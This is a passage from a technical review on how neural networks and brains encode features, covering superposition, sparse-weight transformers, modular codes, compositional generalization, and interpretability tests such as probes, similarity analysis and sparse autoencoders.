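where L² is the sum of the squares of all that feature's weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is proportional to the weight and the second is the same for all weights, so those above λ/(1 − L²) grow and the others shrink. As L² approaches 1 this threshold rises, until only the largest weight is left.

Two unrelated features may happen to have their largest weight on the same unit. With m units, the probability is 1/m for any two features. In half of these cases the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and one of them has to move. In the other half the signs are opposite, as with green and red on one unit, and a ReLU at the output removes the interference. The expected number of pairs that stay together among n features is therefore

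n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n(n − 1)/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives about 64 pairs that share a unit when there are 256 units, and still about four when there are 4,096. Trained toy networks came close to these numbers, but each of their inputs contained only one feature, so sharing a unit never caused an error. Training would probably move features that often occur together onto separate units.

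Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units' activity can have the same effect as the penalty. A mixed unit could thus result from a shortage of units, from faster learning or from chance in the starting weights. To show that a network stores more features than it has units, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends using a specified decoder to recover more features than there are units.

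If starting weights can produce mixed units, other starting conditions might prevent them. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes small networks that began training with negative biases. A unit with a negative bias stays inactive unless its input is strong, so training is less likely to reinforce its weak responses to other features. When the bias faded before the network had begun to learn, fewer units ended up responding to a single feature. Adding units increased the number of single-feature units, but their share was highest when the network had as many units as features.

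### Architectures built for simpler codes

Other designs put the pressure towards simple codes into the network itself. One from 2022, the *softmax linear unit* (SoLU), makes the units in a layer compete. If their summed inputs are u₁, u₂ and so on, unit i has the activity

uᵢ × e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + …)

Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become activities of about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so the strongest unit's lead grows from four times to about 80 times. This increased the number of units with a single recognizable meaning. However, the design also moved much of the superposition to a less visible place. Many features remained mixed together in the faint activity of the weaker units, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A later step, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, could amplify that faint activity enough for the next layer to use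 it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the connections throughout the network. Spreading a feature over many units takes many connections. In the rotated code, for example, a readout for green needs two weights, but it needs only one if green has its own unit. Requiring most weights to be zero therefore favors codes that use few units for each feature.

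The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept about three-quarters of the activities at zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task well.

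Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Fixing every unit outside a circuit at its average activity left task performance intact, but fixing the few units inside it the same way severely damaged performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit is active for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, much like the unit that green and red shared. Sharing a unit loses no information here because a mark can't be both single and double. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

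A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging the activity of an open-bracket detector over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. They confirmed this, and found that very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero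 weights.

Sparse weights don't remove all mixing either. Only some units in the circuits had one meaning across all the training data. In harder tasks, a single concept was often still spread over several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even with sparse weights, or that their models were too narrow, with thousands of units where millions might be necessary. Circuit size is also only an indirect measure of the code, since a small circuit can contain units with mixed responses.

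*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models used for comparison. A weight can still take part in several circuits, so an explanation that works for one task may not cover everything the weight does.

A sparse model may also help researchers study a dense one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translated its activity to and from that of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model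 apparently represents some of the same features, spread over more units.

Some restrictions reduce performance much less. Barez and colleagues describe language models fine-tuned so that each attention operation draws on only a few earlier words, with performance close to the original. This limits which words exchange information but not how many features share a unit, so it leaves the mixing within each word's activation pattern largely unchanged.

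## How does the structure of the data shape the code?

The same network can learn different codes from different data. Gale and colleagues got many more local units by making the inputs sparser. The code also depends on which values of different variables occur together. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how this affects one simple kind of network.

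### When separate units save energy

The network is a linear autoencoder. It turns a list of variables into unit activities by taking weighted sums and adding constants, and it must recover the variables exactly from those activities with further weighted sums. Activities can't be negative, because neurons can't have negative firing rates. The optimal code is the one that meets these conditions with the least energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. The question is whether that code is *modular*, meaning that each unit depends on at most one variable.

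Suppose two variables, s₁ and s₂, each average zero. A mixed unit has the activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The constant b costs energy, so it should be just large enough to keep the activity from going negative. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data, the unit's average squared activity is

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ + b²

Two separate units with the same weights and their own constants, b₁ and b₂, use

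w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂²

The first two terms are the same in both, so the mixed unit is cheaper when

b² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ < b₁² + b₂²

For uncorrelated variables the term with ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is zero, and only the constants matter. With both weights equal to 1, three small data sets give these costs:

| Data points (s₁, s₂) | Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Mixed unit, b² | Separate units, b₁² + b₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
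| (±1, ±1) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| (±1, ±½) and (±½, ±1) | −1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first data set, both variables can be at their lowest at the same time, so the mixed unit needs a constant of 2 and separate units work better. In the last data set, one variable is always zero when the other is at its lowest, so a constant of 1 is enough and mixing works better.

One mixed unit isn't enough to recover two variables, but a second one with activity s₁ − s₂ + 1 makes the same saving, and both variables can be recovered from the pair. This is the earlier rotated code for green and square, with constants added. The weight penalty doesn't favour the rotated code or separate units, because for a given strength of encoding it is lowest whenever the variables' directions are at right angles, as they are in both codes.

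To rule out mixing, separate units have to be more efficient than mixed ones for every choice of weights. Dorrell and colleagues give a geometric test for this. For the three data sets in the table, separate units are best if a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose the circle of radius 1. The square in the first row and the octagon in the second both enclose the circle, but the diamond in the third cuts through it. For correlated variables, the test uses an ellipse instead of a circle.

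In 2023, Whittington and colleagues proved that networks of this kind give separate units to statistically independent variables. The newer theory includes their result, because independent variables take all their extreme values in every combination. But independence isn't necessary. The variables in the octagon are dependent, since (1, 1) never occurs, and separate units still have a lower cost than mixed ones. The same is true for correlated variables if all four corners occur. When some of the points (±1, ±1) are more common than others, giving the variables a positive correlation ρ, the best mixed unit with weights of size 1 has weights of opposite sign. Its cost is 4 − 2ρ, compared with 2 for separate units, so it is higher for every correlation below 1.

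With three or more variables, separate units don't always have the lowest cost even if every pair of variables is spread out, although one corollary in the paper is worded as if they did. Suppose three variables are each 1 or −1 and their product is always 1. All four combinations of any two variables occur, but the three are never all −1 together. A single unit that adds up all three therefore needs a constant of only 1, and its cost is 1, compared with 3 for separate units.

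Dorrell and colleagues extend part of the theory to variables with several dimensions, such as a colour with four values. If all 16 coloured shapes occur, the most efficient code represents colour and shape in separate units. This result doesn't determine how the colour units represent the four colours. The eight-unit compositional code and Thorpe's six-unit mixed code are both modular in this sense, because no unit in either depends on both colour and shape.

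### Removing corners from the data

The exact condition holds only for linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether its general trend held in nonlinear ones. In one task, the network received a nine-by-nine-pixel image with one pixel on and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The network had 25 hidden ReLU units, with penalties on activity and weights. When all 81 combinations of region and position were equally common, each hidden unit represented either the region or the position. Networks without these constraints learned units that responded to both.

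Removing several combinations from one corner of the nine-by-nine table produced mixed units, but removing only the corner point did not, and neither did removing points along the diagonals. Repeating some of the diagonal points, which makes region and position correlated, caused less mixing than a corner cut that made them equally dependent. An autoencoder for three variables and a model trained on 12,288 images with six varying attributes showed the same pattern.

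The structure of the data also shapes the code in recurrent networks that have to produce two rhythms. When one rhythm is exactly twice as fast as the other, cos t and cos 2t are never both −1, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. The network then mixes the two rhythms in the same units. If the ratio of their speeds is irrational, the rhythms eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the network represents them in separate units.

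In the theory, the network has to recover every data point perfectly, so a single point in a corner can determine whether the units are separate or mixed, however rarely it occurs. Dorrell and colleagues tested four corner points, one of which made up only 1% of the data. The network used separate units when the penalty on errors was high, but when the penalty was lower it mixed the variables and recovered the rare point imperfectly. Real networks make such errors all the time, so how often a combination occurs probably matters more than the theory implies. The theory also leaves out noise, limits on connections and anything else the units might have to compute.

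### Place and reward in the brain

Two experiments on *grid cells* published in 2019 seemed to conflict. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice of places. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice but that the cells still responded only to place. Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards rewards, so the cells responded to both place and reward.

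Whittington and colleagues had suggested that only one of the experiments produced mixing because of where the rewards were. Statistical independence can't explain the difference, because rewards were more likely at some places than at others in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues attribute it instead to the range of combinations of place and reward position. Butler's animals spent some periods looking for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible. In Boccara's experiment the rewards stayed in the same positions all day, which ruled out many combinations.

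Dorrell and colleagues simulated this with a linear recurrent network that moved around a three-by-three room and reported its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was at a random place, and in the rest it was at one of two fixed places. The units stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, and became mixed only when all rooms had them. The account fits both experiments but came after them. A stronger test would vary the range of reward positions that animals encounter and check whether their cells change as predicted.

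The theory also gives two reasons to doubt that mixed selectivity always exists to let readouts compute more functions, which is the purpose Rigotti's work on the prefrontal cortex suggests. Mixing can simply save energy, and some of it may appear only because the analysis leaves out a variable. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each unit represented one object. When the researchers analysed the units as if they knew of only two objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. Dorrell and colleagues don't claim that this explains most mixed neurons, and they accept that some cells combine position and speed for a purpose.

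### When overlap helps

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues mostly used features that occur independently of one another, so overlap between their directions caused errors. Words in real text are far from independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network with features taken from Wikipedia text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network had to compress this list into a much smaller layer and then reconstruct it.

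Correlated features can help restore each other. Suppose green and unripe always occur together, and the network stores both in one unit with weights of 0.71:

h = 0.71 × green + 0.71 × unripe

The output for green is 0.71h, or 0.5 × green + 0.5 × unripe, which correctly equals 1 when both are present. Half of that comes from green itself and half from unripe, which would normally count as interference. Storing each feature in its own unit would need two weights of 1, so the squared weights would add up to 2 instead of 1.

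The benefit shrinks gradually as the two features occur apart more often. When two equally common features share a unit and point in the same direction, the best linear decoder explains a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance, where ρ is their correlation. This is 50% for independent features, as with green and red in one unit earlier, and 95% for a correlation of 0.9.

Prieto and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why *weight decay*, a penalty on squared weights, encourages such codes. If a network with m units stores d features at full length and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, its squared weights add up to about d. If it instead keeps only the m directions in which the features vary most, the sum is m. The second option works well only if the features are correlated enough for m directions to capture most of their variation.

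The trained networks largely behaved this way. With 200 units, words with related meanings, such as names or sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 units and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. This evidence is visual and comes from two-dimensional maps of the word directions. The directions for the 12 months, which are easier to check, formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the text, where January occurs more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder restored the months with an R² of 0.98 even though none of their directions was at right angles to all the others.

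"Christmas" lay near the months it tends to occur with, so the presence of "December" helped restore it. When a text mentioned every month, the months' contributions nearly cancelled around the circle, so they didn't produce a false "Christmas".

The ReLU was still important. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames very badly when each was the only word in the input, but reasonably well in real text, with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better than when the word appeared alone. In passages with similar words but no "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the output at zero. In a network with 800 units, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one. The figure of 522 doesn't show how many words benefit from overlap, because a linear decoder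 also works for a word whose direction is nearly at right angles to all others.

When features are correlated, a small angle between two of their directions may reflect how often the features occur together rather than a shortage of units. Comparing the number of features with the number of units can also exaggerate the shortage, because 12 correlated months may vary mainly in a few directions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six units. With six to ten units it used the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues had found, and with 12 units it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the rest.

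### Structure that comes from the task

Circles also appear where correlations can't explain them. Networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, arrange the numbers in circles even if every pair occurs exactly once. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to *value-coding features*, directions along which a quantity such as a coordinate varies continuously. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, which is easy to compute by subtracting coordinates. The network received only the cities' identities as input, and no pair occurred twice.

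A linear readout trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others from the network's vectors with an R² of 0.98. Replacing all dimensions except the coordinate directions with their averages lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinate directions lowered it to 22%. The network therefore uses the map to answer, and the map exists because of the task.

Training a network on several tasks at once can also push it towards a code that generalizes. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that feedforward networks learned to represent variables *abstractly*, in the sense that Bernardi and colleagues tested in monkeys with cross-condition generalization. This happened whether the networks learned from correct answers or from rewards. The networks could then learn new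 tasks from a few examples.

The coloured shapes suggest how this could happen. A network that only has to tell green from red can discard shape. If it has to answer many questions, each comparing a different weighted sum of colour and shape with a threshold, it can answer them all using one direction for colour and one for shape. Giving each question its own direction would take far more units. But a linear readout would need more than those two directions if many of the questions were exclusive ors.

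Johnston and Fusi suggest that the variety of animals' natural behaviour could produce abstract codes in the same way, and that such codes may be common in higher brain regions. Their networks show that this is possible, but not that brains acquired abstract codes this way.

### How many combinations does training need?

The 2026 paper on linear, orthogonal representations described the geometry a code needs for reliable generalization. The same researchers had earlier studied which data lead a network to learn that geometry. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks from scratch to recognize two attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute had n values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other attribute. They then tested whether the networks could classify the combinations left out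 of training.

With three values and two combinations per value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations but often fell sharply on new ones. For handwritten digits in different colours, digit recognition dropped by around 78%. Some attributes transferred much better, and accuracy for orientation dropped by only 3% in one collection. If anything, these results are too favourable, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations.

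Performance still dropped by 60% to 80% with four times as many images of the same combinations. In this experiment, each value appeared in only one combination, for instance red circles, green squares and blue triangles. Such data doesn't distinguish "red" from "circle", so a network that uses shape to name the colour makes no mistakes in training, and more pictures of the same three objects can't correct it. The result shows that more images can't replace missing combinations. It doesn't show whether they would help if the combinations were more varied.

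Accuracy on new combinations rose when training covered more values or more combinations. The networks' internal codes changed along with it:

| Share of combinations in training | Attributes readable with a readout trained on all combinations | Accuracy on new combinations | Structure of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Attributes entangled |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Additive structure begins to form |
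| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% for most collections | Sums of parts explain over 80% of the variation |

In the middle range, a readout trained on every combination can recover both attributes, but one trained on only some combinations often fails on the rest. The code therefore contains the information before it becomes compositional. Uselis and colleagues controlled which combinations the networks saw, so their results are better evidence about the effect of data than a comparison of finished models would be. The results are weaker evidence that the additive structure itself causes the higher accuracy, since the two rose together.

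They also prove that if a code is additive and all its parts are sufficiently independent, a readout can learn to classify every other combination from just two combinations per value. For four colours and four shapes, that means eight objects, close to the minimum of seven derived earlier for exact totals. However, the eight objects must link all the colours and shapes through shared values. If red and green occur only with circles and squares, and blue and black only with triangles and crosses, each value appears in two combinations, but a readout can still treat "triangle" as evidence against red.

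Models pretrained on large image collections did better than networks trained from scratch, but none generalized perfectly from two combinations per value. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape and related attributes. All the pretrained models improved when the readout was trained on more combinations. Even LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple".

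Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They built families of tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Each module is a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables gives a small network that defines the task. A standard feedforward network had to produce the right output from an input and a description of the task. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32.

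The researchers held out part of each family for testing, up to 99.9% in some experiments. Generalization improved as the number of tasks grew, and the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the size of the family. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they can memorize more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of units a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, and is far smaller than the number needed to memorize every combination separately.

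In one version, the task was described only indirectly, by a set of worked examples. A linear readout couldn't recover the modules from the examples at all, but it could recover them from the trained network's third hidden layer, with an R² of 0.90. The network reached 0.97 on new tasks.

Much of the disagreement with Uselis and colleagues comes from different meanings of "data". Redhardt and colleagues increase the number of different tasks, while Uselis and colleagues found little benefit from increasing the number of images per combination. Both studies find that more varied combinations help. Redhardt and colleagues also note that a network can't learn a module that never occurs, and that training fails to cover the family if some modules occur only with each other, as in the example with two separate groups of colours and shapes. The first version of their paper had a less guarded title,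 *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

The studies still differ in how much coverage the networks needed. In one, the best results required more than 75% of combinations, while in the other a very small share was sometimes enough. Percentages are a poor way to compare them because the same percentage can represent very different numbers of objects. If objects have two attributes with ten values each, 1% of the combinations is a single object, but with ten such attributes it is 100 million. If those 100 million are chosen at random, any two values of different attributes occur together in about a million of them. The image networks also had to learn the attributes from pixels, while in several of Redhardt's versions the modules were already easy to read from the description.

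*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a study of robots that learn to follow instructions, gives some support to this explanation. Training always covered a third of the possible sentences. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, or 180 combinations, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the new ones. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, or 48 combinations, it succeeded on 29%. The smaller vocabulary reduced the number of training combinations from 60 to 16, so each verb occurred in about four of them instead of ten.

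The benefit of larger networks is less certain. *COGITAO* (2025) found that increasing model size from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not significantly improve generalization to new combinations in visual reasoning tasks. But these models all trained on 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps only with enough data. Uselis and colleagues also got no improvement from replacing their image network with a transformer, which suggests that the choice of combinations was the main limit in their experiments.

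## How can one tell which code a trained network uses?

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but the recordings come without labels, so they commonly use five tests to work out the code. The coloured shapes are good for checking these tests because we already know which code each set of units uses. Below, the dense code assigns its 16 patterns to the objects at random.

### What single units respond to

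The oldest test is to show the network objects one at a time and note which ones switch a unit on. This identifies the code correctly when all 16 objects are shown. A unit responds to one object in the local code, to four objects that share a colour or shape in the compositional code, and to eight objects with nothing in common in the dense code.

A compositional code can look local if the test objects don't include enough combinations of features. For example, if the only objects shown are a red circle, a green square, a blue triangle and a black cross, each unit responds to exactly one object and seems to represent the whole object rather than its color or shape. A compositional code can also look dense if it is rotated, because each unit then responds to a mix of features even though the features still have separate directions.

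In large networks, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a unit most and look for what they have in common. This method is less reliable than it seems. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated single units of BERT, a language model, and people saw a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Nearby points in that space tend to belong to similar sentences, so the sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction are related.

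In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested how well 560 people could interpret features of image networks. Features taken from sparse descriptions of a whole layer were easier to interpret than single units, especially in the deepest layers. These features also contributed more to the networks' decisions.

### A probe that finds "red" where there is none

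A *linear probe* is a linear readout that researchers train to detect a chosen feature. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in networks' activity, such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

A linear probe for red works perfectly on the compositional code, where it needs only the red unit. It usually fails on the dense code, since the chance that a linear probe can pick out the four red objects is below 5%.

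A probe for red also works perfectly on the local code, even though, as Olah points out, that code has no red feature. A probe on the local code can pick out any set of objects, including sets that nobody would call a feature. Dense codes in wide layers have the same problem. If the dense code used random patterns over 1,000 units instead of four, the 16 patterns would almost certainly be linearly independent, so a probe could again pick out any set.

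A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. A probe that always outputs "not red" is right for 75% of the objects. In the four-unit dense code, a probe can reach at least 81% by identifying only one of the red objects. Untrained networks are therefore a useful comparison. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) probed a network for whether a chess player could still castle, and the probe scored 0.89 even when the network was untrained. Castling rights depend partly on how long the game has lasted, so the probe could succeed without a representation of the board.

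A low score from a linear decoder doesn't prove that the network fails to encode a feature, either. When green and red shared one unit, a linear decoder explained only half of each colour's variance, but a decoder with a threshold recovered the colours almost perfectly when they were rare.

### Testing the probe on new combinations

Holding out some combinations exposes the local code. Suppose the probe for red learns from circles, squares and triangles, and the test uses crosses.

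The results match those for the unseen green square. In the compositional code, the probe classifies all the crosses correctly. In the local code, it gives the same answer for all four crosses if its weights for them start at zero, so it scores 50% when red and non-red crosses count equally. In the dense code, no probe, linear or not, can beat 50% on average over random assignments. One particular dense code might pass by chance, so researchers should repeat the test with other features and other held-out shapes. Neuroscientists use the same method to measure cross-condition generalization in the cortex.

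A code can pass this test without being purely compositional. The earlier code with units c, s and e × c × s passed for any e below 1, even though its third unit was conjunctive. A compositional code can also fail, for example if most red objects in the probe's training set are circles and the probe learns to rely on shape. If the network itself was trained on red crosses, the test shows how it represents familiar objects, not how it would handle new ones.

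Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, check for composition without training a probe. In an image network, the vector for a pink ball minus the vector for a ball, plus the vector for an elephant, came close to the vector for a pink elephant. The same arithmetic works in the compositional code for the coloured shapes but not in the local code.

The vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was also close to the sum of the vectors for separate pictures of each. Ten such sums beat a baseline. This is weaker evidence of a compositional code, because in a local code the patterns for two objects also add up when both are present.

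### Comparing patterns of similarity

*Representational similarity analysis* compares whole activity patterns, so it doesn't require a probe for each feature. Researchers measure how similar the patterns are for every pair of objects, then correlate the resulting table with a template of the similarities a given code would produce. Haputhanthri and colleagues used compositional and conjunctive templates on vision-language models. In the compositional template used here, an object's similarity to itself is 1, and its similarity to an object that shares one feature is ½.

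We can measure how similar two objects' activity patterns are by subtracting each unit's average activity and taking the dot product. The compositional code's similarities then correlate perfectly with the compositional template, but the local code's similarities also have a correlation of 0.63 with it. That 0.63 comes entirely from comparing each object with itself, where both the code and the template have a 1. Many researchers leave these self-comparisons out. Without them, the dense code's correlation with the compositional template is zero on average, and the local code's correlation is undefined because its similarities are all equal.

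The conjunctive template can't distinguish local from dense codes in a wide layer, because both codes give different objects nearly uncorrelated patterns. Even in a dense code, two random patterns over 1,000 units typically have a correlation of only about 0.03 in magnitude.

Similarity tables also can't show how many units a code uses for each class, as the networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky illustrated. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give a formula that explains why. If an input has feature values z and the network's activity is Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions, the dot product for inputs i and j is

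(Azᵢ) · (Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

AᵀA contains only the dot products between feature directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves AᵀA unchanged but can completely change what each unit responds to.

Two different codes can produce the same dot products between a layer's responses. Suppose a layer has 100 units and represents two classes. In one code, each class has its own unit, which has a value of 10 for inputs from that class. In the other, each class has its own half of the units, which each have a value of 1.41. All other units are at 0. Two inputs from the same class have a dot product of 10² = 100 in the first code and 50 × 1.41² ≈ 100 in the second, and inputs from different classes have a dot product of 0 in both. These codes can therefore be distinguished only by looking at the responses of individual units.

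### The same features can look different in two networks

Researchers often compare the similarity tables of two networks, or of a network and a brain, to find out whether they represent the same things. Liu and colleagues show that superposition distorts this comparison. When there are many inputs and their features are independent with equal variance, the comparison score is approximately the cosine between the two networks' AᵀA tables.

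Suppose two networks each store four colours in two units. One places green opposite red and blue opposite black, while the other places green opposite blue and red opposite black. Their similarity score is only 0.5, even though they store the same colours. The score is higher, 0.82, between a network that stores only green and red, in separate units, and one that also stores blue in a third unit.

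If two networks each store the same n features in m units, using random feature directions, their similarity score is roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is about 0.09, so the networks look almost unrelated.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest recovering the features first and then comparing them. In simulations where a decoder could recover the features, the score stayed near 1. In pretrained image models, estimated features also matched better than raw activity did. This result is consistent with superposition, but its strength as evidence depends on how well the estimates capture the models' real features.

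### Changing the activity

None of the tests described so far shows that the network uses a feature. To test this, researchers change the activity along the feature's direction and observe the effect on later layers or the output.

Suppose researchers subtract the pattern for a blue circle from the pattern for a green circle and add the result to the pattern for a blue square. In the compositional code, this turns off the blue unit and turns on the green one, which gives the pattern for a green square. In the dense code from earlier, the blue circle is 0010, the green circle 0100 and the green square 1011. The same step would produce the green square's pattern only if the blue square had the pattern (1, −1, 2, 1), which on-off units can't produce.

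The local code again comes close to passing. The step sets the green-circle unit to 1 and the blue-circle unit to −1, while the blue-square unit stays at 1. A readout that sums the green units now detects green, and one that sums the square units still detects a square, but the green-square unit is off. An experimenter who checks only colour and shape separately would wrongly conclude that the intervention had produced a green square, so the test must also include behaviour that depends on the combination.

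| Test | Local | Compositional | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that switch on one unit | 1 | 4 with a shared feature | 8 unrelated |
| Probe for red, trained on all objects | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect in under 5% of assignments |
| Probe for red, tested on held-out crosses | 50% | 100% | 50% on average |
| Correlation with compositional template | 0.63 | 1 | 0.33 on average |
| Correlation with conjunctive template | 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 on average |
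| Blue-to-green step from circles gives the green square's pattern | No | Yes | In about 2% of assignments |

The template scores in the table include each object's comparison with itself.

An intervention can fail even when the probe has found a direction that does represent the feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a layer that copies information about the previous word into the current word's vector along new directions. The feature "toxic" then has two directions, one for the current word and an "echo" for the previous one. A probe may find the echo, while the network's next word depends more on the original direction. Wattenberg and Viégas call this account speculative, but it would explain several reports that the best direction for predicting behaviour differs from the best one for changing it.

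### Searching for features without labels

All these tests start from features that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without such a list. It is a small network trained on the recorded activity x of a layer. It computes a long list of values called *latents*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from them:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x′ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

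Each latent zᵢ has a direction dᵢ, and together these directions form a *dictionary*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a large language model, training minimizes the average of

|x − x′|² + λ(z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + …)

The second part is an *L1 penalty*, which favours explanations with little total latent activity.

This penalty favours latents that represent conjunctions. In the compositional code, the directions for green and square have length 1 and are at right angles. With separate latents for green and square, the penalty for a green square is 1 + 1 = 2. With one latent for the combination, the penalty is the length of the combined vector, √2 ≈ 1.41.

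A wide dictionary can make a compositional code look like a local one. A dictionary with eight latents can have one for each of the four colours and four shapes, but a dictionary with 16 can instead have one for each coloured shape. The green-square latent needs weights of 1.41 on the green and square units and a bias of −1.41, which give it an activity of 1.41 for a green square and 0 for everything else. Both dictionaries rebuild every pattern perfectly, but the one with 16 latents has a penalty 29% lower. Penalizing the number of active latents instead also favours the wider dictionary, because it uses one active latent per pattern rather than two. When features combine in billions of ways, no dictionary has room for every combination, so common combinations are the most likely to get their own latents.

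### Composed, absorbed and split latents

Trained dictionaries show signs of this bias. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation in these directions with about four active latents per direction, and many directions appeared to be combinations of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2 itself uses the simpler concepts.

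A related problem is *absorption*, in which the latent for a general feature fails to activate when a more specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent in a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B that detected words beginning with S, but not "short". A latent for "short" represented that word's first letter instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to wrong ones, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The penalty again causes the problem, because every "short" begins with S, so one latent can represent both facts with a penalty of 1.41 instead of 2 and no loss of accuracy.

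A researcher who used the S latent as a detector would get most cases right but not notice the exceptions. One remedy is to train each of several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own, so that the general latents have to cover cases the specific ones would otherwise handle. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance.

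Dictionaries can also *split* a feature across several latents. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters, and so with only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on accuracy and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2, they found that a simple two-valued property, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Finding more latents in a wider dictionary therefore does not prove that the network has more features.

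### Dictionaries that hardly learned

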